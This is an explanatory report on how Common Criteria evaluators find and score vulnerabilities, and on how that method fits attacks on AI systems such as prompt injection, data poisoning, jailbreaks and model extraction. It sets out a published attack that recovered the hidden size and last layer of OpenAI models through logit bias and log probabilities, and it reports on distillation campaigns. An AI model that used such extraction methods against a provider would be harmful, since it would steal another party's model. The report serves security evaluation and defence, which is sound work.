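# Security evaluation of AI systems against model extraction, data poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks

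## How independent evaluators find vulnerabilities and rate attackers

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A company that wants a certificate for a router, an office printer or a login system submits the product to an independent laboratory. The laboratory studies the documents, tests the functions, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Evaluators follow the Common Methodology, which lists the minimum they have to do and gives a point system for rating how capable an attacker would have to be to exploit a weakness. Government agencies from twelve countries, including the United States, Germany, France and Japan, contributed to the methodology.

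People now also attack AI systems, often by methods quite unlike breaking into a router. Attackers can reconstruct a model from its answers, plant material in its training data, hide instructions in documents it reads, or word a request so that its safeguards fail. Whether an evaluator could find and rate these attacks with the same procedure depends on the details of that procedure.

### Who does what

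The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines four roles. The sponsor commissions the evaluation and makes sure the laboratory receives the evidence it needs. The developer makes the product and supplies that evidence, including design information. The evaluator, who works for the laboratory, examines the evidence, runs the tests and reports the results. The certification body, which the methodology calls the "evaluation authority", runs the scheme, monitors the laboratory and issues the certificate. These must be separate organisations to prevent undue influence on the evaluator, except that the sponsor and developer may be, and often are, the same company. For example, Combitech's *Current certifications* lists OpenText as both sponsor and developer of a multifactor login product that Combitech's laboratory evaluated.

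The target of evaluation is the product, or the part of a product, that the laboratory examines. The security target is the document in which the developer states what the product protects, against whom and how. It also fixes which configurations the evaluator will test and what the surroundings must provide, such as a locked room or a single network connection. A weakness counts only if an attacker could use it to violate one of the security requirements in the security target, so the developer shapes the result by choosing what to claim. If a chat assistant's security target made no claim about harmful output, coaxing harmful output from the assistant would not make it fail.

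For each item the criteria require, the evaluator gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Every verdict starts as inconclusive. The overall verdict is a pass only if every item passes, so one successful attack that the product should have resisted is enough for the product to fail.

The methodology exists in more than one edition, so anyone checking a score needs to know which one was used. The Board published CEM:2022 in November 2022, and it corresponds to ISO/IEC 18045:2022. In May 2026, ISO/IEC replaced its version with a fourth edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The new edition lists its main changes as terminology, the evaluator's individual tasks and alignment with the criteria. It also makes the annex on vulnerability assessment binding, whereas CEM:2022 offers the annex's point system as guidance. Certificates with 2026 numbers on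 Combitech's list still cite CEM:2022, and the points and bands below come from that edition. Anyone scoring an attack under the 2026 edition should use the values in its own annex.

### From public search to verdict

In vulnerability analysis, the evaluator searches for weaknesses that could defeat the product's security claims, then tests whether an attacker could exploit them. The evaluator also follows up on anything suspicious found in the other parts of the evaluation, which cover the design, the manuals, the development process and ordinary functional testing.

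The evaluator first checks that the copy being tested is the product described in the security target, with the same unique reference and one of the stated configurations. The evaluator also checks that the copy is properly installed and in a known state.

The evaluator then searches public sources. At the lowest level of scrutiny, these include mailing lists and security forums that report known flaws. Higher levels add specialist publications and research papers, and still higher levels add conference proceedings. The Board includes this step because easily available information and attack tools make a given attacker more capable, but it cautions that a publicly known weakness may still be hard to exploit.

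From the second level up, the evaluator also reads the developer's documents to guess where the product might break. A typical place to start is an interface with a needlessly complicated specification, where the evaluator might ask how it handles malformed input. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board sorts general weaknesses into five groups. Bypassing means getting around a security function, for example by acting after the product checks a permission but before it relies on it. Tampering means corrupting or disabling the function, perhaps by overfilling a buffer. A direct attack targets a mechanism whose strength depends on how many possibilities an attacker must try, as when someone guesses passwords. Monitoring means learning secrets from signals such as timing or power consumption while using the product as its manual prescribes. Misuse covers poor guidance and wrong settings that leave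 the product insecure without the user noticing. The analysis does not cover weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself.

The result is a list of potential vulnerabilities. The evaluator removes any that the operational environment rules out and records why. For example, a flaw that requires opening the case may not matter if only authorised staff can reach the machine. The rest become candidates for testing, and the evaluator ranks them by how likely each flaw is to exist, how strong an attacker would have to be, and how much control the attacker would gain.

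In a penetration test, the evaluator tries to exploit one of these suspected weaknesses. The evaluator writes down how to set up the equipment, what state the product must be in, what to do to it, what to observe and what result to expect. These instructions must allow a second evaluator to repeat the test and get an equivalent result. Ad hoc tests are also allowed if the evaluator records them. The evaluator doesn't have to test weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit.

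The evaluator does not always have to complete an attack. If an experiment reveals some bits of a secret key, for example, the evaluator has to consider how an attacker would get the remaining bits, and may then estimate and justify the effort required. Sometimes only a complete attack is convincing evidence. For any attack that works, the evaluator calculates the attack potential, a point score for the effort the attack needs, and compares it with the strength of attacker the product is supposed to resist. The final report lists every weakness found, with its origin, the requirement it violates, a description and the points for each factor in the score.

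### Five levels of scrutiny

The developer's claims include one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, which the standard labels AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The thoroughness of the search and the strength of the assumed attacker both increase along this scale, but not always at the same levels.

| Level | What the evaluator searches | Attacker the product has to resist |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources, with the security target and the manuals at hand | Basic |
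| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the functional specification, the design and the security architecture, without a fixed plan | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also a selected part of the implementation, such as source code, with a focus on areas of concern | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | All of the design evidence and the implementation, by a method set out in advance | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | High |

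AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker, but AVA_VAN.2 requires more work from the evaluator. At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluator may sample the evidence and follow up anything suspicious noticed during the rest of the evaluation. AVA_VAN.4 doesn't allow sampling. The evaluator has to describe the search method beforehand, should agree it with the certification body, and has to show that the search covered all the information supplied. For AVA_VAN.5, the Board copied the tasks from AVA_VAN.4 as far as possible but assumed a stronger attacker.

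Whether a vulnerability causes a product to fail depends on the strength of attacker the evaluation assumes. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker of that strength could use it in the product's operational environment, and residual if only a stronger attacker could. A weakness that requires an attacker of Enhanced-Basic strength is residual in an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, and the product passes with the weakness on record. In an AVA_VAN.3 evaluation, the same weakness is exploitable and the product fails. Certified products may therefore have known weaknesses, and a certificate is evidence of resistance only up to a stated strength of attacker. Even at AVA_VAN.5, there can be residual vulnerabilities that only an attacker "beyond High" could use.

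The Board notes that several weaknesses may each require a strong attacker to exploit alone but a weaker one in combination, because one flaw can make the next easier to exploit.

### The point table

To score an attack, the evaluator picks the level it requires on each of five factors and adds up the corresponding points to get the attack potential.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | a day or less 0; up to a week 1; up to 2 weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to 2 months 7; up to 3 months 10; up to 4 months 13; up to 5 months 15; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
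| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not exploitable |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time runs from when an attacker first suspects a weakness until they carry out the attack, including the time spent developing it. Proficient people know the security behavior of this type of product. Experts also know the underlying algorithms and protocols and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps need expertise in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

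Knowledge of the product is restricted if the developer shares it with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if only particular teams inside the company have it, and critical if only a few individuals do. The window of opportunity covers how long an attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. It is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult if it needs a month or more or at least a hundred copies. Standard equipment includes free downloads and simple attack scripts. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, and the Board's examples include hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Equipment is bespoke if it has to be specially made, if its distribution is controlled or if it is very expensive. This is the only rating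 in the table that depends directly on price.

The total falls into one of five bands.

| Points | Attacker needed | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | all five |

In the Board's example, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5, but an attack worth 21 points succeeds against its product. An attack with that score requires a High attacker, and the product should have withstood one, so the evaluation fails.

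Time has the most weight in the table. An attack that takes more than six months scores 19 points even if a layman could do it with public information, though that score still falls in the Moderate band. The factors can also substitute for one another, since an expert may need less time than a proficient person and good equipment may make up for missing expertise. Motivation has no row, although the Board counts it among the ingredients of attack potential. The Board explains that the value of an asset is subjective and that, except at the extremes, motivation is a poor guide to how probable an attack is. One score covers both identification, which means discovering and demonstrating an attack, and exploitation, which means repeating it on another copy of the product with instructions in hand. For smartcards, evaluators use a separate scoring document, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity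 agency, lists in a version adopted in December 2025.

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board describes the values as "not mathematically proven". Evaluators may choose intermediate values for cases near a boundary, may have to adjust the points for a particular technology, and must use a different approach if the certification body prescribes one.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, law firms run a document server on their own machines. Its security target states that users can open only the documents that a colleague has shared with them, and the developer claims AVA_VAN.2. Users can also download documents bundled into an archive. The server checks the user's permissions when the request arrives, but reads the list of documents again when it packs the files. A user who replaces the list in between receives documents they have no right to see. The evaluator notices this flaw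 while reading the design documents, writes a test and obtains a forbidden file.

The score then depends on what an attacker without those design documents would need. An attacker with a trial copy might take about ten days to find the gap and hit it reliably, which scores 2 points for elapsed time. The evaluator judges that this takes an expert who knows how servers process simultaneous requests and can use that knowledge to devise a new attack, which adds 6 points. Only a manual that the developer gives to partners under a non-disclosure agreement describes the archive function in enough detail, so the required knowledge of the product is rated restricted, which adds 3 points. The attacker needs an ordinary account and a few minutes on the live server, which counts as easy access and adds 1 point. A laptop, a free tool for intercepting web requests and a short script count as standard equipment,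 which adds 0 points.

The sum is 12, which falls in the Enhanced-Basic band. At AVA_VAN.2, the weakness counts as residual, so the server passes. It would have failed if the developer had claimed AVA_VAN.3.

The score depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. A colleague who thinks a proficient person could have found the gap would award 3 points for expertise instead of the first evaluator's 6. The total would drop to 9, making the attack Basic, and the server would fail at every level. If somebody published a working script with instructions, the score would fall from 12 to 1 even though the server hadn't changed. A layman could then use the script within a day, with public information and standard equipment, so only the point for easy access would remain.

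The Board's worked example shows how the chance of guessing a passcode is converted into points. A terminal admits users who enter a number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, less 14 forbidden runs, or 5,026. The terminal limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. On average the attacker has to try half the numbers, 2,513, which takes just under 42 hours. The Board gives the attack a total of 1 point and calls this too low for a rating, although Basic begins at 0 in its own table. By that table, an attack that takes days (1 point) and needs easy access (1 point) should score 2. If the attacker has to spend all 42 hours at the terminal, access is arguably moderate and the total is 5. All of these totals lie in the lowest band, so the verdict is the same,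 but it seems wise not to read much into a difference of one or two points.

### Four attacks on AI systems

Most of the vocabulary needed here comes from the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Four kinds of attack matter for the comparison with the Common Criteria.

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. The attacker uses the same interface as any customer, without breaking into the developer's computers to steal the weights, the file of numbers produced by training. Extraction usually yields part of the model or an approximation, whereas stealing the weights yields the exact model. Evaluators have long experience with the server weaknesses that allow such theft, but extraction exploits answers that the product is supposed to give.

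Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker might do this by publishing text that the developer later collects from the web. If the misbehaviour stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input, the planted weakness is called a backdoor.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user or operator. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. NIST calls the attack "indirect prompt injection" when the instructions arrive through such content rather than directly from the user.

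A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is normally the user, and NIST classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks. A prompt injection may use similar wording, but it often harms the user, whereas a jailbreak defeats a restriction that the developer has imposed on the user.

### What the procedure takes for granted

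The methodology relies on several assumptions that hold well enough for routers and document servers but may not hold for attacks on AI systems.

One is that a flaw is a local defect that somebody can repair. When an evaluator finds a problem, the report names the organisation responsible for resolving it and recommends a timetable, and the developer may correct the design or the code during the evaluation. Flaws can also be repaired after certification. On 21 July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned on its *Common Criteria* page of a critical vulnerability in a certified Cisco router and advised users to update to a later software version. Repairing the document server above would take a few changed lines of code, but if a language model obeys an instruction hidden in an email, there may be no such lines to change.

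The procedure also treats an attack as specific to one product. The Board describes finding a vulnerability as producing a step-by-step script that an attacker can use on another copy of the same product. Evaluators do look for flaws already reported in similar products, but the table has no entry for how many products an attack works on. An attack that works on one maker's router gets the same points as one that works on the routers of ten makers, even though the second is worth far more to an attacker and the effort of developing it is spread over many targets.

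After testing, the evaluator divides the attack scenarios into those that succeeded and those that failed. Repeating a test should give the same overall result, apart from details such as the time and date in a log. The pass-number example is a partial exception, because there the evaluator converts the chance of success into the time an average attacker would need, which works when the odds are known and constant. The basic model doesn't cover attacks that rely on unlikely chance events, although an evaluator may cite that reliance as a reason to depart from the rating in the table. A chat assistant can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, so the outcome would depend on how many attempts the evaluator makes.

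The evaluation also assumes that the product stays fixed. The unique reference, known state and stated configuration help ensure that the results apply to the product the customer installs. The Common Criteria makes some provision for change through requirements on how developers handle reported flaws, which the OpenText certificate mentioned earlier includes, but the penetration test results still apply only to the version tested. That version is harder to identify for an AI service whose operator can replace the model, filters or hidden instructions from one day to the next without the customer installing anything.

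The point system depends most on the assumption that finding an attack takes the attacker real effort. A product earns more points in the table when an attacker needs more time, expertise or inside knowledge. The Board recognises that the effort required can fall sharply, since others may build tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely. It treats this as an exception to the usual relation between expertise and equipment. If a program can search for attacks by itself, an evaluator has to decide whose time and expertise to count. The closest match in the table is probably specialised equipment, which covers more extensive attack programs and adds 4 points.

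## Smartcards: rating the discovery of an attack apart from its use

Smartcards have a built-in chip that holds secrets, such as the key a bank card uses to prove it is genuine. An attacker can buy a few and take them apart at leisure. The companies that make and test smartcards score attacks with a point table much like the general one, but they rewrote it to suit how these attacks develop. In slides explaining why, the French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI noted that researchers use smartcards intensively to develop attacks and protections, that the state of the art moves extremely quickly, and that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly.

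The rewritten version is now part of the EU's certification scheme. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), evaluators rate the discovery of an attack (identification) separately from its repetition (exploitation). ENISA explains that organisations relying on certificates to manage their risks need to know how much effort an attack takes to demonstrate, and how much it takes once somebody has published a script online.

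### From the first attacker to the second

Identification includes building any equipment the attack needs. ENISA assumes that the first attacker leaves a script of the method and that a different person uses it for exploitation.

Suppose an attack works only if the attacker disturbs the chip at one exact instant. The first attacker may have to reverse-engineer the chip from measurements of its power consumption to find that instant. A later attacker can read it in the script and only has to time the disturbance. Exploitation therefore often takes less time and expertise, and it seldom requires inside knowledge because the script already includes it. Evaluators usually estimate the effort of exploitation without carrying it out in full, and they have to justify the estimate in their report.

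ENISA describes full sharing of the script as the worst case. It concedes that assuming full sharing can be wrong, particularly when criminals attack for profit and would have to share the method with rival gangs.

An attempt in late 2024 to repeat a published attack gives some idea of how much publication helps others carry out an attack. In a two-year project, researchers at NinjaLab had found a leak in the Infineon security chip inside the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in, and had shown that an attacker could use the leak to extract the secret key and clone the device. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how his team at the security firm NCC Group tried to replicate the attack in two weeks. The team couldn't get commercial probes in time, so it made one from thin coaxial cable. It captured the chip's electromagnetic signal and could make out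 the details that leak the key, but ran out of time before recovering the key.

The publication evidently saved the team most of the search, but the team still had less to work with than ENISA's second attacker, who receives complete instructions. ENISA's expertise ratings reflect this difference by classing somebody who can implement an attack from a newly published paper as an expert, and somebody who can only follow an available procedure with detailed settings as proficient.

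The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, extends the split from smartcards to software in *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021). It argues that finding a software flaw often takes skilled reverse engineers, but that anyone may then be able to exploit it with tools from the internet.

### The points for each phase

Each factor in the smartcard table has two sets of points.

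| Factor | Levels, with points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0 / 0; under a day 1 / 3; under a week 2 / 4; under a month 3 / 6; over a month 5 / 8; over four months 6 / 10 |
| Expertise | layman 0 / 0; proficient 2 / 2; expert 5 / 4; multiple experts 7 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0 in both phases; restricted 2 in both phases; sensitive 4 / 3; critical 6 / 5; critical+ 9 / not practical |
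| Copies of the product | under 10: 0 / 0; under 30: 1 / 2; under 100: 2 / 4; over 100: 3 / 6 |
| Equipment | none 0 / 0; standard 1 / 2; specialised 3 / 4; bespoke 5 / 6; multiple bespoke 7 / 8 |
| Open samples | public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Time earns more points in exploitation than in identification, probably because a slow attack hinders a thief with many cards to get through more than a researcher who needs to succeed once. The number of copies replaces the general table's window of opportunity, since ENISA assumes that attackers can study the cards they buy for as long as they like. The equipment rating depends mainly on purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised and anything above that is bespoke. "Critical+" is an extra level for knowledge that only a few individuals have. Open samples are copies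 on which the evaluator can run test programs that an ordinary card would not accept.

The evaluator adds the points for discovering an attack to the points for using it, and the sum determines how strong an attacker the chip is judged to withstand. According to CCDB (2013), an edition of the Common Criteria Development Board's smartcard document, the explicit instruction to add the points dates from December 2007.

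| Total points | Strongest attacker the chip withstands | Levels the chip can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | no rating | none |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 31 or more | High | all five |

In the general table, 25 points are enough for all five levels. The smartcard table requires 31, but an attack also collects points twice.

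### One attack scored in full

In a slide presentation on the method, Thiebeauld (2015) rated a statistical attack that extracts a complete AES encryption key from a secure element, a chip built to protect secrets. In this type of attack, the attacker records a signal such as the chip's power consumption during many encryptions and works out which key best explains the recordings. Thiebeauld's points match the current EU table.

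| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a month, 3 | under a day, 3 |
| Expertise | expert, 5 | proficient, 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | critical, 6 | public, 0 |
| Copies of the product | under 10, 0 | under 10, 0 |
| Equipment | specialised, 3 | specialised, 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26, so the chip withstands a Moderate attacker. It can meet AVA_VAN.4 but fails AVA_VAN.5.

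Inside knowledge contributes the most points in the first phase and none in the second, because the script already contains it. Only the second phase's 9 points apply to someone who has the script, but the verdict depends on all 26. ENISA adds the two phases' points because together the phases make up the complete attack. A bank deciding whether to replace its cards after an attack is published would probably care more about the 9 points.

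### When attacks get old

Some new attack techniques also work on other products. The certification body sets a date after which evaluators no longer award points for the time or expertise spent developing such a technique, only for the work of applying it to the product being evaluated. The bodies in the EU scheme harmonise that date. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the European text behind ENISA's version, calls a technique "mature" after that date.

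Suppose an expert needs more than a month to develop a technique, and a proficient person can later apply it to a new chip in two weeks. After the agreed date, the points for time and expertise in identification fall from 10 to 5. An unchanged chip that scored 31 before the date then scores 26 and no longer meets AVA_VAN.5. Certification bodies must agree on the date, so it may lag behind what attackers are doing.

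An evaluator may also have private experience that makes an attack look easy. ENISA tells laboratories to distinguish procedures available only in-house from those available outside, and to rate the difficulty for outsiders.

Under another rule, exploitation earns no points if the first attacker extracts a master key shared by all copies of the product, because the script can then contain the key. If the key in Thiebeauld's example were a master key, the total would fall from 26 to 17, and the chip would withstand only a Basic attacker.

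ENISA expects an evaluator to spend no more than about three months attacking a product. A determined attacker might spend longer, and the score has to reflect how long the attack would take, so the evaluator may extrapolate. The evaluator can assign the levels for more than four months only if measurements or analysis show how the required time grows. Intuition or a lucky success isn't enough. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to do more testing than it planned.

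Open samples also help here. An evaluator who knows a sample's key can stop after recovering part of it and estimate the time for the rest. The evaluator then scores the attack twice, once as an attacker without the sample would have to perform it and once as the laboratory did, with points added for the sample. Normally the lower total counts. The developer also has to consider "sibling products", similar products already on sale with fewer protections or more functions. If attackers could practise on one of these, the evaluator adjusts the points for the sample.

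An attack may also be "not practical", meaning that nobody could complete it in a way useful to an attacker. A single "not practical" entry gives the chip a High rating. ENISA suggests a general time limit of three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards, but prefers to judge each scenario separately. An attack that takes a week is not practical if an online service deactivates the card's individual keys within days of a reported loss, but one that takes a year may be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system.

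An attack counts as impractical if the number of copies it needs reaches a limit. In identification, the limit is 2,000 or n/(1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower, where n is the number of products the maker expects to build. In exploitation, it is 500 or n/(1 + (log n)³), whichever is lower. For 20,000 products, the limits are 1,025 and 248 copies respectively.

### Testing time and legal force

ENISA suggests about three person-months for testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5, not counting the vulnerability analysis. It suggests one to three person-months for testing a product built on an already certified chip. A laboratory may deviate from these figures if it gives the certification body its reasons.

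The points above come from version 2 of ENISA's document, dated February 2025, which was then a draft without legal force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added version 2 to the documents that apply to smartcard evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. The regulation took effect on 29 December 2025, and version 2 applies to certifications, reassessments and re-evaluations begun on or after that date. Certifications already under way could continue under the earlier version.

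Under the regulation, a change in the threat environment, such as improved attacks, may also call for reassessing an unchanged product. If the product fails, the certification body should withdraw its certificate, and can then issue a new one with a different scope.

### Where the smartcard method fits badly

Evaluators also apply the smartcard tables to other devices, partly because there are few established alternatives. GlobalPlatform, an industry association that certifies secure components, uses them to rate attacks on its members' products. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs the association's group of attack experts, criticised this practice in May 2026 in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*.

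He argues that the method was designed for cards that often share a secret key, carry fairly simple software and are hard to update, so physical attacks matter most. Many phones and other connected devices have individual keys, so losing one key compromises one device. The greater danger for these devices is a remote attack that is easy to extend to other devices, and the table has no factor for that. The count of copies mainly reflects how many chips an attacker destroys in physical experiments, which matters little for an attack over a network.

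Connected devices also receive regular patches. Under the EU regulation, removing an exploitable vulnerability from a certified product counts as a major change, which should lead to re-evaluation. That may work for a card that stays in use for years, but it is hard to reconcile with frequent software updates.

O'Donoghue's worked example is an attack on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a phone's processor separate from the main operating system. The attacker already controls an Android process and combines four flaws to take over the protected area. O'Donoghue gives each flaw 6 to 8 points for identification, assuming one expert works for up to a week or up to a month, depending on the flaw, with one device and standard equipment. Under ENISA's table, the same ratings add up to 8 or 9 points per flaw.

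ENISA has evaluators score the whole attack path once, which favours attackers who chain flaws together. Expertise and equipment count at the highest level that any step requires, so three more flaws mainly add time. For example, if the complete attack takes one expert more than a month with standard equipment and public information, identification scores 11 points. If a layman with the script then needs less than an hour, exploitation adds 2 points for standard equipment, and the total of 13 is too low for any rating.

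O'Donoghue reports that successful remote attacks on these environments are rare in the field, that almost all of them combine several flaws, and that most flaws can't be exploited. The score doesn't reflect that difficulty. It may still fairly measure the danger after publication, at least until owners install the patch. He also lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit.

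For smartcards, ENISA lists the types of attack every evaluation must consider, from physical tampering to software attacks, and certification bodies can supply rated examples. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, found no commonly recognised equivalent for software. Their laboratory at Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications had to evaluate a program that authorises electronic signatures on a server. The applicable standard required AVA_VAN.5 but gave no detailed method for developing tests at that level.

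They scored their test using a table from a French certification scheme for software products. The test sent forged signing requests to the server's cryptographic module and tried to crash the service. They gave it 7 points for more than a month's work, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge, 1 for easy access and 2 for specialised software. The total was 29, above the 25 they needed to show that the test was demanding enough.

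The attack gets 11 points for knowledge because the evaluators read the source code to look for flaws. If an outsider could learn the same things by reverse engineering, those points would disappear and the total would be 18, plus whatever the extra time added. O'Donoghue raises the same question about software in general. A check against a separate scoring system for vulnerabilities also rated the attack's complexity as "high", but that single rating can't confirm the individual points. Without a shared catalogue of attacks, another laboratory has little to compare the score with. GlobalPlatform's expert group plans to produce a catalogue of software and hardware attacks, and a rating method that accounts for how software attacks work.

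## Model extraction: recovering part of a commercial language model through its interface

Unlike smartcard owners, customers of a commercial language model never hold a copy of the product. The model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send it text and receive answers through an interface. The provider keeps the weights secret, and often the model's size as well. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could still compute some of the weights from the answers. OpenAI and Google have since changed the interfaces that the attack relied on, so the case is now historical. It is unusually well documented, because the researchers published their costs and OpenAI confirmed the results.

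### Why the answers reveal the last layer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The last layer computes the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed matrix of weights. In the LLaMA family of open models, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while the hidden state has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the model.

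The list of scores is s = Wx, where x is the hidden state with h numbers and W is the weight matrix with h columns. Every list is therefore a weighted mix of the same h columns. In a toy model with five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, every answer contains five scores, all mixed from the same two columns. Once an attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every later list is a combination of those two. An attacker who doesn't know h can find it by counting how many lists they collect before new ones are just combinations of the earlier ones.

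Real lists never fit this pattern perfectly because of rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in a set of lists and measures how much each contributes. The contributions drop sharply where the real directions end and rounding noise begins. The team tested this method on six open models of known size, and the number of directions before the drop was within one of the true size for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 instead of 768, and the team showed that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

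The same calculation also yields the last layer, but only up to an unknown transformation. Changing the coordinates of the hidden state and adjusting W to compensate would leave the answers the same, so an attacker can't tell from the answers which version the provider uses. To check the recovered matrix, the team solved for the transformation that best matched it to the true weights of the open models. The remaining error was at most 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2 × 10⁻² for a random matrix.

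### What the team recovered from OpenAI's models

No provider the team knew of showed customers the full list of scores, but OpenAI's interface showed the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature known as logit bias. The team combined the two features over many queries to reconstruct complete lists, learning about four scores per query.

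At that rate, recovering the whole layer of a model with the dimensions of the smallest LLaMA would take about 33 million queries (4,096 lists of 32,000 scores, divided by four). Finding only the hidden size would take only about 4 million, because the attacker needs slightly more than 4,096 scores from each list.

With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Finding the size | Recovering the layer |
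|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million queries, $1 | under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million queries, $2 | under 40 million queries, $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million queries, $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million queries, $200 | under 400 million queries, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million queries, $800 | under 400 million queries, $8,000 (estimate) |

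OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the team not to publish the last two. Carlini and colleagues write that both attacks worked on all five models, but they state in the notes to their results that they didn't run the layer attack on the last three, to protect the weights. They therefore have measured results for the layer only from ada and babbage.

The recovered layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it would hold about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to further layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. However, the hidden size gives some indication of a model's total size, and the layer might help with other attacks. Later that year, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described the known attacks on large language models as recovering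 isolated components.

### How providers closed the gap

The team told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The team's proposed defences included removing logit bias altogether, which would take away a feature legitimate customers use to constrain a model's output. They also included forbidding the use of logit bias and log probabilities in the same query, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. This would make the attack more expensive but would not prevent it. The team's best method without log probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

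These repairs resemble the ones the Common Criteria expects. The weakness comes from the model's architecture, but the attack depended on two optional features of the interface, which a provider can restrict without retraining the model. Providers can't do the same when an attack needs only the model's ordinary answers.

### Copying behaviour from millions of answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Competitors can also distill a model without permission, and they don't need to recover any of its weights to do so.

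In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying the capabilities of its model Claude this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies and reported much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
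|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic.

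A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their pattern, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow capability. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. To decide who was behind a campaign, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The accounts often ran through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

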